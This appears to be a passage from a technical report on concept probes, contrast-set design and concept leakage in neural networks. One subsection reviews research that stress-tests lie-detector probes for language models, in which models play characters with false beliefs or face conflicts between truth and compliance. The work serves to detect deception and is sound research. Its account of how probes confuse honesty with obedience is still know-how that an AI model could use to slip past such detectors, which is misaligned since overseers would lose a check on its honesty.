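In 2018, Been Kim and colleagues used directions of this kind to measure how a model's output responds to a concept. They called the method TCAV, for "testing with concept activation vectors". A concept activation vector, or CAV, is the vector at right angles to the boundary of a linear classifier that separates examples of the concept from other examples. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, restate the sensitivity of an output f to the concept as

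S(h) = v · gradient of f at h

The gradient lists how fast the output rises as each activation increases. If the gradient of the urgency score is (0.4, −1) and the sudden-onset direction (3, 0) is scaled to length 1, giving (1, 0), the score's sensitivity to sudden onset is 0.4 × 1 + (−1) × 0 = 0.4. Without scaling, it would be 1.2. Both values are positive, so a small shift towards sudden onset makes the model rate the case as more urgent.

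The TCAV score summarises a whole class of examples:

TCAV score = number of examples in the class with S > 0 / number of examples in the class

If 80 of 100 emergency messages have a positive sensitivity to sudden onset, the score is 0.8. The score ignores the size of each sensitivity, so a concept that always raises the output scores 1, even if it raises it only slightly. Researchers use the scores of vectors trained on random examples as a baseline. In *Concept-based Model Explanations for Electronic Health Records*, Mincu, Loreaux and colleagues extended the method to patient records that change over time.

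A classifier's direction and a difference of means can differ for the same concept, and this affects the sensitivity. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) explains why with two terms from brain imaging. The classifier's direction is a filter, the direction from which the concept is easiest to read, while the difference of means is a pattern, the direction in which activations move when the concept changes.

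Suppose that sudden onset adds (1,0) to the activations and that each extra line in a message adds (1,1). If messages with and without sudden onset are equally long on average, the difference of means is (1,0). The best filter is (1,−1), because subtracting the second number from the first cancels the effect of length. If the gradient is (0.4,1), the difference of means gives a sensitivity of 0.4, while the filter, scaled to length 1, gives (0.4 − 1)/√2, or about −0.42. The two vectors therefore give sensitivities of opposite sign for the same model and concept. TCAV takes its vector from a classifier, so its scores can have the wrong sign for this reason.

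*Shaping & Monitoring* reports that results improved steadily as the direction moved from filter to pattern on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of birds against land or water. Zaigrajew and colleagues put the same dataset in an appendix as low quality because its two background concepts are near opposites. The finding may therefore not carry over to richer lists.

Researchers can also build a direction from the features of a sparse autoencoder. The encoder computes a sparse code z, which lists the strength of each feature, and the decoder turns it back into an approximate activation vector:

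z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

reconstruction = W_dec z

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and W_enc, b_enc and W_dec are the autoencoder's learned weights. The direction is the difference between the average codes, decoded back into activation space:

v = W_dec (average z with the concept − average z without it)

A dictionary for the four messages above might have three features that decode to (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). If the average code is (3,1,1) with sudden onset and (0,1,1) without it, the difference is (3,0,0), which decodes to (3,0), the same result as before. Because the decoder is linear, decoding the difference between two average codes gives the difference between two average reconstructions. With a perfect autoencoder, this would be the ordinary difference of means, so using the autoencoder can help only if it discards something irrelevant or researchers drop some features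 before decoding.

### When a concept is not one direction

For a graded concept such as fever, researchers can replace the logistic probe with a linear regression, which predicts the temperature itself as w · h + b. This works if the activations move steadily along one direction as the temperature rises. The activations for some ordered concepts follow a curve instead. Those for the days of the week tend to form a circle in which Sunday is next to Monday, and no single direction can preserve that order.

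In *MAxBench*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) tested six concepts that each have many values, including animals, countries, days and years. They moved a model's activations to points sampled from each candidate representation, and a language model graded the resulting text from 0 to 2, partly on how many different animals or days it mentioned. In Gemma 3 1B, a single difference-of-means direction averaged 1.04. Taking the differences between every pair of values and keeping the main directions among them raised the average to 1.59. For days, a curve through each day's average activation scored highest in Gemma 3 27B, at 1.93, but in Llama 3.1 8B it scored 1.71, below the flat version's 1.81.

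Much of the advantage over a single direction arises because Appapogu and colleagues centred the multi-directional versions on the concept's average activation but did not centre the single directions. In the smallest model, random points scattered around that average scored 1.39 without any learned directions, although they did much worse in the other three models. These scores measure steering, so they don't show that a single direction would be equally poor at detecting whether a text is about animals.

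Other concepts occupy several separate regions. Crabbé and van der Schaar use the example of stripes in a model that classifies tigers, lions, cows and zebras. The four animals could sit at the corners of a square, with tigers at (0,0), zebras at (1,1), lions at (1,0) and cows at (0,1). A straight line can cut off any one corner, so the model can recognise every animal. But no straight line separates the striped animals from the plain ones, and the difference of means is (0.5,0.5) − (0.5,0.5) = (0,0), so it gives no direction.

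Their alternative, a concept activation region, depends on how close an activation lies to known examples:

density(h) = average similarity to examples with the concept − average similarity to examples without it

If similarity is exp(−4 × squared distance), an activation at (0.1, 0), close to the tigers, has a density of about 0.45, which is positive and so means "striped". In practice, Crabbé and van der Schaar train a support vector classifier with a curved boundary, so they don't have to compare each new activation with every example. Instead of the TCAV score, they report the share of a class's examples that fall inside the region. This share is calculated without the model's output, so it measures how much a class and a concept overlap in the activations but not whether the output responds to the concept.

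A flexible boundary also brings back the risk that the probe, rather than the model, computes the concept. For many concepts, the flexibility seems unnecessary. Zaigrajew and colleagues tried two nonlinear classifiers on 39 facial attributes and four artefacts in skin images, and neither did better than a linear one.

A list may also contain concepts that combine others. Suppose the physicians add "possible meningitis", defined as fever together with neck stiffness. If each symptom has its own direction and scores about 1 when present and 0 when absent, the scores sum to about 2 when both are present, and a boundary at 1.5 detects the combination. But an unusually strong fever score of 1.6 would pass the boundary by itself. No single boundary on this sum could detect "exactly one of the two", since that case sums to about 1, which lies between the sums for neither symptom and for both. It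 is safer to fit a probe for each symptom and apply the rule to their outputs.

A probe for a named concept may combine parts that have no names themselves. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) describes a probe that combined all 256 activations of a physics model to predict errors in estimating a neutrino's direction. The probe's AUC was 0.925, but no single sparse-autoencoder feature passed the researchers' tests for the same concept.

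A direction can mix concepts that merely occur together. *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging* (Nicolson, 2024) studied this with artificial images in which red shapes were increasingly likely to be triangles. Nicolson recommends computing directions at several layers and checking that an expert would expect any overlap between related concepts. In images, a direction can also depend on where the concept appears, so stripes on the left can give a different vector from stripes on the right.

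### Directions from a text description

Labelled examples are expensive, and for image models there is a way to do without them. Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, used CLIP, a model that represents images and text in one shared space. They trained a linear map from CLIP's space to the activations of the model under study. A phrase such as "heart size continues to be mildly enlarged" then goes through CLIP's text encoder and the map, and the result serves as the concept's direction:

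v = map(CLIP encoding of the phrase)

The sensitivity formula is the same as in TCAV. If the network is linear after the chosen layer, the gradient is the same for every image, so researchers can rank thousands of phrases without any images.

Nicolson and colleagues tested this on a classifier for chest X-rays. They trained a second version on data that excluded every patient who had atelectasis (a collapsed lung) but no support device, such as a tube. In this biased data, every patient with atelectasis had a device. For each model, they then ranked 5,000 sentences from radiology reports by how strongly each sentence affected the atelectasis score. The top 50 included 13 sentences that mentioned support devices for the ordinary model and 44 for the biased one.

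The method exposed a large bias that the researchers had planted, but it is less suited to showing that a model lacks a concept. A low sensitivity might mean that the model ignores the concept, that CLIP represents the phrase badly, or that the map loses it. Researchers cannot tell these explanations apart without labelled images. A small labelled test set for each important concept would remove much of the doubt.

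With language models, a concept's description can be used as a prompt for writing examples. Wu and colleagues generated examples this way for less than $0.00006 each. *From Stories to Features* (2026) computed difference-of-means directions for 1,036 concepts from pairs of stories, one about the concept and one about its opposite.

### How the methods compare

AxBench covers 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. Its detection scores are AUC, and for its steering scores, a language model grades the steered text from 0 to 2. The SwordBench figures are also AUC and come from DINOv2, an image model.

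| Method | AxBench: detection | AxBench: steering | SwordBench: faces | SwordBench: skin-image artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic probe | 0.940 | 0.098 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 | – | – |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 | – | – |
| Difference of average sparse codes, decoded | – | – | 0.83 | 0.83 |

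On text, logistic probes and differences of means detect concepts equally well, but the difference of means steers better, as one would expect if it follows the direction in which activations move. Asking for the concept in the prompt steers far better than either, with a score of 0.894.

The logistic probe does better on faces, probably because attributes such as make-up and lipstick often appear together. A typical difference-of-means direction had a cosine similarity of 0.82 with its nearest neighbour among the other concepts, compared with 0.30 for a typical logistic probe. The skin-image scores are averages over only four concepts, and their margins of error overlap.

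Sparse autoencoders scored poorly in AxBench mostly because of how their features were labelled. Wu and colleagues took their concepts from machine-written descriptions of the features. Choosing a feature with labelled examples instead raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917, which indicates that many of the descriptions were poor. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched features to the topic tags on Stack Exchange posts, kept at most the 50 best matches per forum, and tuned the strength of each separately. Their steering scores came close to those of LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but prompting still did better. Their result shows that some features steer well, but a concept on an expert's list may have no such feature.

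Kantamneni and colleagues tested detection on 113 yes-or-no tasks. For each task, they picked the sparse-autoencoder features whose average activations differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128, and fitted a logistic probe to them. They then used a validation set to choose between this probe and five ordinary methods. They selected the sparse-autoencoder probe for 14 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. Adding these probes did not meaningfully help when training data were scarce or unbalanced, and in a direct comparison they did no better than logistic regression when labels were noisy.

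The choice of tokens can strongly affect how probes compare with baselines. Kantamneni and colleagues found that sparse-autoencoder probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of tasks with only the last token, and on 19.6% when they took each feature's maximum over all tokens. The latter figure fell to 8.7% once the baselines could also use all tokens, through the learned weighting described earlier. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) concludes that favourable and unfavourable studies need not contradict each other, since they differ in pooling, features, classifier and baseline.

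A single feature can also cover less than its name suggests. Kantamneni and colleagues found a "living room" feature that scored 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on their French translations, because it did not activate on the French phrase. A clinic with French-speaking patients would want to run the same check on a "stiff neck" feature.

Newer autoencoders have narrowed the gap but not closed it. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) used artificial activations whose true features were known. Logistic probes recovered those features with an average F1 of 0.974, while the best sparse autoencoder reached about 0.88. The design in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) clearly beat earlier autoencoders on one benchmark but only marginally on the 113 tasks. A logistic probe and a difference of means are the better starting point for a concept already on the list. The case for sparse autoencoders is stronger when nobody knows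 which concept to look for.

A high detection score can still be weak evidence about the model. Wu and colleagues also trained a classifier that only counted the words in each text and had no access to activations. It scored 0.914, within 0.03 of the best probe. A language model had written the examples, and texts written to express the same concept tend to share vocabulary. A probe could therefore reach 0.94 on such data largely by detecting those shared words.

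## How should the contrasting examples be built?

A probe can learn any difference between the two groups of examples that predicts the labels, whether that difference is the concept itself or a surface feature such as shared vocabulary. The word-counting classifier in AxBench scored so well because vocabulary helped predict the labels. The main task in building a contrast set is to keep out such surface features, known as label cues.

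### A probe that reads only writing style

Suppose the headache clinic collects 100 notes to train a probe for sudden onset. Emergency-room staff write in clipped phrases, and they see most of the patients whose headaches began suddenly.

| | Emergency-room style | Other style |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden onset | 45 | 5 |
| No sudden onset | 5 | 45 |

A probe that relied only on style and marked every note in emergency-room style as "sudden onset" would classify 45 notes in each row correctly, or 90% overall. Testing it on held-out notes from the same collection wouldn't reveal the problem, because those notes would have the same imbalance. With 25 notes in each of the four cells, the same probe would classify only half the notes in each row correctly, which is no better than chance.

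The imbalance also tilts a difference-of-means direction. If sudden onset adds the vector c to the activations and emergency-room style adds s, the direction is

v = c + (45/50 − 5/50) s = c + 0.8 s

With equal cells, the style term is (25/50 − 25/50) s = 0, leaving only c. Collecting more notes in the original proportions doesn't help, because the difference between the averages still converges to c + 0.8 s. A logistic probe can learn to discount style, but it has only ten of the original 100 notes to learn this from.

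*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examines probes meant to detect whether a language model's prompt came from a test or from ordinary use. When the researchers rewrote ordinary prompts in a benchmark format such as multiple choice, a standard probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. Rewriting them in an academic tone had almost no effect. After the probe was trained on data that didn't tie format to context, it classified the prompts correctly.

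Examples can't be balanced if some combinations of reasoning type and format are missing. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) took deductive, inductive and abductive problems from three different benchmarks (abduction is inference to the best explanation). Probes on Qwen3-14B distinguished the three types with 100% accuracy, but accuracy fell to chance after the researchers statistically removed the effects of the benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the response. Because each benchmark supplied only one type of problem, removing its effect would also have removed any trace of the type of reasoning. Neither result is therefore evidence about whether the model represents types of reasoning. A better test would need all three types of problem in the same format.

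### Five ways to build a contrast set

A minimal pair consists of two texts or images that differ only in the concept. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, made 100 pairs for each of eight concepts, with sentences such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad". The contrasting word always comes last, and the researchers took the activations at that word, so the direction could represent the word rather than the emotion. But in UniAR, a model that generates both text and images, directions from text had on average 84% as much effect on images as directions from images did, which is evidence against this.

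Minimal pairs of images are harder to make. Zeng and colleagues made each pair by editing a neutral picture towards both extremes, with instructions to preserve the pose, framing and background. They inspected every pair and redid those that failed, fewer than 5%. Editing both pictures is sensible because a probe could otherwise learn to recognise edited images. But an edit that makes someone look happier might also make them look younger, and a probe for happiness could then learn to detect age.

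A simulator gives tighter control. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) used one to produce street scenes that were identical except for one concept, such as whether a pedestrian was present. A probe that separates a pedestrian from an empty road may still be detecting any obstacle, even when the scenes are perfectly matched. Scenes with a traffic barrel in the pedestrian's place would help to distinguish the two possibilities.

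Experts can also edit real cases. A physician might change a patient's description of her headache from "it came on within seconds" to "it built up over two days" and leave the rest of her message alone. This keeps the realistic detail, but it takes expert time and can change a second concept. The patient in the edited message has been ill for longer, and if her neck is stiff, the slower onset makes meningitis more likely and a bleed around the brain less likely. A probe trained on many such edits might learn the length of the illness or the suspected diagnosis instead of the speed of onset. The physician can vary the edits, for example with "it built up over an hour this morning", and should also change some gradual headaches into sudden ones.

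Matching real cases avoids artificial text. Researchers pair each message that reports sudden onset with one that doesn't but is similar in style and comes from a patient of similar age. They can match only on features they have recorded, so unrecorded differences remain. Matching also discards data. Matching the clinic's 100 notes on style alone would leave 20, with five in each cell.

Templates make it easy to generate many pairs, but a language model that writes them may use characteristic words for each side. Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) tried to limit this in *AutoLexSteer* when they built directions for steering a model from one word to a related one. GPT-4o wrote lists of clues, such as "money, finance, teller, account" for *bank* and "money, finance, bonds, reserve" for *treasury*. The shared clues keep the topic constant. Filters removed lists that contained the answer or a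 near-synonym, as well as pairs whose lengths differed by more than two tokens. Only about 130 of every 500 pairs passed all the filters.

One of those filters would be a mistake in a contrast set for testing. Wang and colleagues dropped pairs when a probe on the model's activations separated the two lists with an AUC below 0.70. That makes sense for steering, but a test set filtered this way would favour cases where the model already separates the concept.

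Near-miss negatives use the concept's vocabulary without expressing the concept, as in "I suddenly remembered that I'd run out of headache tablets". They stop a probe from succeeding just by detecting the word "suddenly". But if most of them contain "not" or "last year", the probe can learn those words instead, so some positive examples should contain them too.

A probe can also do well on one set of near misses and poorly on another. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes for harmful requests. The probes clearly beat a words-only baseline on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, but they lost much of that advantage on an independent set, where they flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

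### Four concepts written over sentences from old books

In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) describe a full procedure for generating pairs. They built contrast sets for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They use the term "delineation" for separating examples of a concept from everything else.

The researchers began with a draft definition. A language model that had no access to the draft wrote examples with and without the concept, and the researchers labelled these independently. When they compared their labels with the draft, they found features they had used but not written down. After two or three rounds they had a final definition, which for ambition was a character's desire to achieve a goal, result or higher status through effort, skill or courage.

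To keep the examples with and without the concept alike, the researchers took 30,000 passages of one to three sentences from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books. GPT-4o then imitated the sentence structure of each passage twice, once with the concept and once without. In one pair for the concept of ambition, Jake aims to reach a million followers this year, while Sarah needs her followers to see something. The setting changed every five examples, with settings such as sport, politics and music.

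A separate GPT-4o prompt relabelled every example. Its labels matched human labels on 98% of a checked sample for ambition, 93% for envy and 92% for each of the other two concepts. The researchers kept only pairs whose members received opposite labels, and dropped any pair that named the concept or used certain close synonyms. For ambition, they dropped pairs with any word containing "ambit" or "aspir". The final sets had between 8,296 and 15,350 examples.

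The researchers tested seven language models and found similar patterns in all of them. In Llama-3-8B, probes for ambition at the last token reached about 92% accuracy, but a probe on the average of the input embeddings (the vectors that represent each token before the first layer processes it) reached 87%. The book passages controlled for sentence structure, but word choice still predicted most of the labels.

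Abdelwahab and colleagues reply with a test on 50 stories of 32 sentences each, in which the concept appears in only two sentences. The output of a probe on the latest word's activations rose in those sentences and fell afterwards. A probe on the running average of activations did not show this pattern, so they conclude that the model does more than pool words. This comparison is weak because a running average over a long story dilutes any signal, including one that comes from words alone. Averaging the input embeddings within each sentence would have been a fairer test.

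The instructions for negative examples also ruled out the opposite of the concept, so the ambition set was designed to exclude characters who have given up on their goals. A probe could therefore learn to detect the topic of ambition without learning to tell whether a character is ambitious.

Abdelwahab and colleagues call label cues "leakage", and Wang and colleagues use the same word when a clue gives away the answer. In this report, "concept leakage" means extra information in a model's own representation of a concept. A label cue is instead a fault in the examples, and rewriting them can remove it without changing the model.

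### High accuracy without the concept

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured how well a probe can do when its training set contains no example of the concept. They studied ResNet50, a standard image classifier, and 148 kinds of object. For horses, they trained an ordinary probe on 50 images with a horse and 50 without. They then ran it on other images without horses until it mistook 50 of them for horse images. Finally, they trained a second probe to separate those 50 images from ordinary images without horses.

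Probes trained without the concept averaged 74% accuracy at detecting the real objects, compared with 81% for ordinary probes. The two kinds of probe also had similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62. By comparison, the directions for sinks and toilets, which often appear in the same room, had a similarity of 0.44.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues attribute much of the ordinary probes' accuracy to spurious correlations, such as the one between roads and cars. The experiment alone doesn't show this, because the ordinary probe's output determined which images were used to train the probe it was compared with. Some of the images wrongly classified as horses may have shown cows, and a probe that responds to four legs and a coat has learned part of what a horse looks like.

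Their proposed measures of alignment, meaning how well a direction captures the intended concept, address this more directly. "Hard accuracy" is accuracy after the researchers replace the background of each test image with a random one. The segmentation score uses an outline of the object:

segmentation score = average of (positive contributions from inside the outline / all positive contributions)

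The contributions are the amounts that each part of the image adds to the probe's output. The third measure is robustness to changes that leave the object in place, such as flipping the image, removing its colour, adding noise or swapping the background:

robustness = 1 − average of |v · d| / |d|

Here v is the concept direction scaled to length 1, and d is the change in activations. The table gives results for probes trained on 50 images with each object and 50 without. The outline-trained probe learned to match the object's position in the image. The combined direction is the average of that probe's direction and the logistic one.

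| Method | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic probe | 0.829 | 0.551 | 0.161 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.804 | 0.535 | 0.143 | 0.908 |
| Outline-trained probe | 0.633 | 0.590 | 0.231 | 0.990 |
| Combined direction | 0.831 | 0.571 | 0.193 | 0.957 |

The logistic probe's accuracy fell from 0.829 to 0.551, close to the chance level of 0.5. Using the same weights at every position in the image raised its hard accuracy only to 0.571, and no method exceeded 0.607. The test images may explain some of the drop, because they look unnatural and the object may cover as little as 1% of the picture. High robustness is weaker evidence than it seems, because a random direction in a space of many thousands of dimensions is nearly at right angles to almost any change and would also score close to 1. Hard accuracy is the most useful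 of the three measures for the headache clinic, which could test for it by moving the sentence about sudden onset into notes written in other styles.

### Separating truth from obedience

Researchers who build lie detectors for language models want a probe that detects truth. But in most text a model produces, the true answer is also the more likely one and the one that follows instructions. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin et al., 2026) tested eight earlier probes, and an adapted version of one of them, on data that separated these three properties.

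The researchers first had language models answer factual questions either as a helpful assistant or as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. The system prompt, which sets the model's role, revealed the label because every false answer came with a character's prompt. So the researchers also placed both the true and the false answer after the character's prompt. In Llama 3.3 70B, the AUC of a probe that relies on the follow-up question "Did you lie?" fell from 0.901 to 0.328. An AUC below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank false answers as more truthful than true ones.

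In the next sets, truth conflicts with one other property. In the compliance set, the system prompt requires an answer in square brackets, and the model's reply to 7 + 6 is either "(13)", which is correct but breaks the rule, or "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. In the likelihood set, a game rewards wrong answers until the model assigns them a higher probability than right ones. In a third set, the model plays a character who privately holds a false belief but is free to answer either way.

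The table shows AUCs for five probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training data | Both answers after the character's prompt | Truth against likelihood | Truth against compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair: yes or no to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.325 | 0.791 | 0.046 |
| One pair: yes or no to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.956 |
| 129,776 paired honest and dishonest replies | 0.901 | 0.639 | 0.032 |
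| True and false statements about cities and translations | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.105 |
| The same statements, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly | 0.975 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Both probes built from a single minimal pair failed. One scored 0.956, but it scored only 0.196 on the characters' original answers and 0.000 on the private-belief set. With one pair, nothing averages out the difference between the words "yes" and "no".

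More pairs did not solve the problem. In the large paired set, the honest and dishonest replies follow the same prompt, so a probe cannot infer the label from the prompt alone. But an honest reply repeats information from the prompt and a dishonest one contradicts it, so a probe could learn to detect agreement with the prompt instead of honesty. The probe trained on this set scored 0.032 on the compliance set in Llama, 0.989 in Gemma 3 27B and 0.355 in Gemma 4 31B. The same contrast set can evidently yield different directions in different models, so the test needs repeating for each model.

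The probe improved with added examples in which truth and compliance conflict, such as an order to answer "No" when asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. The perfect compliance score is unsurprising, since the probe had trained on similar conflicts. The rise from 0.885 to 0.975 on the characters' answers is better evidence, because the training data contained no such characters. Other confounders probably remain. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three conflict sets but only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

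For sudden onset, the clinic would list what usually accompanies it, such as severe pain and a frightened tone, and look for cases that break the pattern. A mild headache that began in seconds and an agonising one that built up over a day would both belong in the set.

### Checks for every contrast set

A text-only baseline shows how well the words alone predict the label. Researchers train a simple classifier on word counts or averaged input embeddings, using the same training and test examples as the probe. For images, the equivalent is a classifier trained on the raw pixels or on the background with the object blanked out. If the baseline scores 87% and the probe 92%, only the 5-point difference could come from the model's processing. The probe's accuracy on the examples the baseline gets wrong is also worth reporting.

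Shuffling the training labels is a common check, but it can't show whether a probe relies on label cues. Abdelwahab and colleagues found that accuracy fell to about 50% after shuffling, but the accuracy of a probe that relied only on emergency-room style would fall just as far, because shuffling also breaks the link between style and label. Accuracy well above 50% would reveal a mistake in the procedure, such as choosing the best of many layers by test score.

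In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a stricter check called the control task. It gives each word a random label that stays the same in training and testing, so a probe can succeed only by memorising words. A probe that scores 92% on the concept and 90% on the control task is flexible enough to have achieved the first score by memorisation. The control task guards against overly powerful probes, but a simple probe that passes could still be detecting a cue instead of the concept.

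Testing on data from another source is more demanding. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes to tell right from wrong answers to medical exam questions. A language model rewrote 500 questions in four styles, each with a right and a wrong answer, so style could not predict the label. Probes trained on the textbook style had an average AUC of 0.775 on new questions in that style. Their average AUC was 0.095 lower on the other three styles, of which clinical notes were the hardest. On two other exam collections, the AUC fell by 0.12 and 0.21.

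Rewriting questions from the harder collection to look like the original ones made almost no difference (0.559 against 0.561), and Mishra and colleagues suspect the cause is how the harder collection's wrong answers were constructed. Balancing the styles within one source would not have revealed this problem. Theodoridis and colleagues tested their probes on simulated towns not used in training, a milder test because the same software drew every town. In chess, researchers can go further by placing the pieces at random.

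Finally, experts should read a random sample of the pairs without seeing the labels. For each pair, the clinic's physicians would say whether sudden onset differs and whether anything else on their list differs. Abdelwahab and colleagues relied on students for their labels, which may be good enough for envy but not for signs of a brain haemorrhage. If the physicians find no faults in 60 pairs, up to about 5% of all the pairs could still be faulty (the 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number checked). Lowering that limit to 1% would require checking about 300 pairs with no faults.

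## What is concept leakage, and is it always harmful?

A model's representation of a concept can carry more information than the concept's true value does, even when a contrast set is free of label cues. This is called concept leakage, and researchers first described it in concept bottleneck models.

### A correct score that gives away the answer

Suppose the headache clinic trains a bottleneck model to predict whether a patient needs a brain scan. Half the patients need a scan, and half have a fever, which is equally common among patients who need a scan and those who don't. The model's fever score takes four values.

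| | Needs a scan | Doesn't need a scan |
|---|---|---|
| Fever | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| No fever | 0.2 | 0.1 |

A doctor who reads any score above 0.5 as "fever" will be right about every patient. But anyone who knows how the scores are encoded can also use them to tell who needs a scan.

The mutual information I(A;B) measures how much knowing A reduces the uncertainty about B. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. C is the true value of a concept, Ĉ is the model's score for it, and Y is the label. Knowing whether a patient has a fever doesn't reduce our uncertainty about the scan, so I(C;Y) = 0. Knowing the score removes all uncertainty about the label, so I(Ĉ;Y) = 1 bit.

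Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, distinguishes two forms of leakage. In task leakage, a concept's score says more about the label than the true concept does:

I(Ĉi;Y) > I(Ci;Y)

In leakage between concepts, the score for one concept says more about another concept than the true values would:

I(Ĉi;Cj) > I(Ci;Cj)

The fever score shows task leakage. If the higher value in each row marked a stiff neck instead of the need for a scan, the score would show leakage between concepts.

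Ordinary training can produce such scores. Developers often train both halves of the model together to minimise a concept loss plus a task loss, each equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. Fever scores fixed at 0.9 and 0.1 would give a concept loss of 0.105 per patient, while the leaky scores give 0.164. But the leaky scores can reduce the task loss from 0.693, the loss from guessing, to almost zero. Giving the concept loss more weight may not help much, because scores of 0.99 and 0.98 carry the same code and add less than a tenth as much concept loss. Leakage can also arise when developers train the two halves separately. For example, a detector that is less sure about fever in short messages passes on some information about length.

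Two groups described the problem in 2021. Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect an output, and found that accurate concept detectors did not rely only on the relevant parts. Mahinpei and colleagues showed that graded scores let the second half of a model use information about other concepts or about the label. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes an early experiment in which a model classified handwritten digits as odd or even. One version of the concept list covered only two digits, so the true concept values were identical for the other eight, but the model's scores still leaked information about those eight.

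### Measuring leakage

The simplest measure compares a model's accuracy with the best that anyone could do from the true concepts. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, define it as

surplus accuracy = max(model's accuracy − best accuracy from true concepts, 0)

One experiment used pictures of ten kinds of clothing and footwear, with eight concepts, such as "tops", that were too broad to distinguish a T-shirt from a pullover. A model using only the true concepts could reach at most 60% accuracy. An ordinary bottleneck model reached 91.19%, and the surplus of about 31 percentage points is a measure of leakage. This measure can miss leakage when the concept list is good. After the researchers added three concepts about seasons, the true concepts allowed 100% accuracy, so no model could show a surplus, however much its scores leaked.

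The F1 gap that Debole and colleagues used to compare labelling methods can still work in that case. They rank the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, starting with the weakest. They then train linear classifiers on the first concept, the first two, and so on, once with the model's scores and once with the true values:

gap = F1 from the model's first ℓ scores − F1 from the first ℓ true values

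The measure averages the gaps, counting negative ones as zero, and rescales the result to a maximum of 1. The weakest concepts, which come first in the ranking, should carry little information about the label, so a large gap there suggests leakage. But a linear classifier can miss part of a code. In the fever example, it would classify at most three of the four score values correctly.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, measure what the scores add once the true concepts are known:

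I(Y;Ĉ|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|Ĉ,C)

H is the uncertainty that remains about the label. For the fever score, this gives 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Because C covers the whole list, a score that only repeats another listed concept adds nothing here, although it can count as task leakage under the earlier definition. To estimate the two terms, the researchers train one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts plus the model's scores, then compare their losses. On artificial data with known amounts of leakage, the estimates mostly rose and fell with the leakage. A few were negative, although the true quantity cannot be. This can happen when the classifier with more inputs overfits and does worse on new data.

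*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) introduces two more information scores. For concept-task leakage, researchers take each concept, subtract what its true value reveals about the label from what the model's score for it reveals, and average the differences. Interconcept leakage is the corresponding average over pairs of concepts. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues calculated both scores for four kinds of model. The models sorted pictures of fictional robots into two types by their body parts.

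| Model | How it handles concepts | Concept-task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | One score per concept | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embedding model | A vector of numbers per concept | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | A probability distribution per concept | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based model | Learns concepts and label jointly | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

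The energy-based model scores near zero because it predicts the robot's type directly from the image until someone corrects a concept. Its concept scores therefore don't have to carry extra information. This means a low leakage score is not evidence that a model's predictions depend on its concepts. The differences among the other three models are uncertain, since each figure comes from a single training run.

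### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to pass on only a yes or no for each concept, which would turn the fever scores into 1, 1, 0 and 0 and destroy the code. Two models of this type reached 52.25% and 57.68% on the clothing task, below the 60% that true concepts allow. Removing the surplus information therefore lowered accuracy by more than 30 points. These yes-or-no, or "hard", concepts can still leak, because the pattern of a model's errors can encode information. According to Makonnen and colleagues, Mahinpei's group also found leakage with hard concepts, though it was weaker.

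Kalampalikis and colleagues kept graded scores but restricted which concepts could affect which answer. For example, T-shirts, pullovers and shirts could depend only on the "tops" score. This also eliminated the surplus, and accuracy was about 57%.

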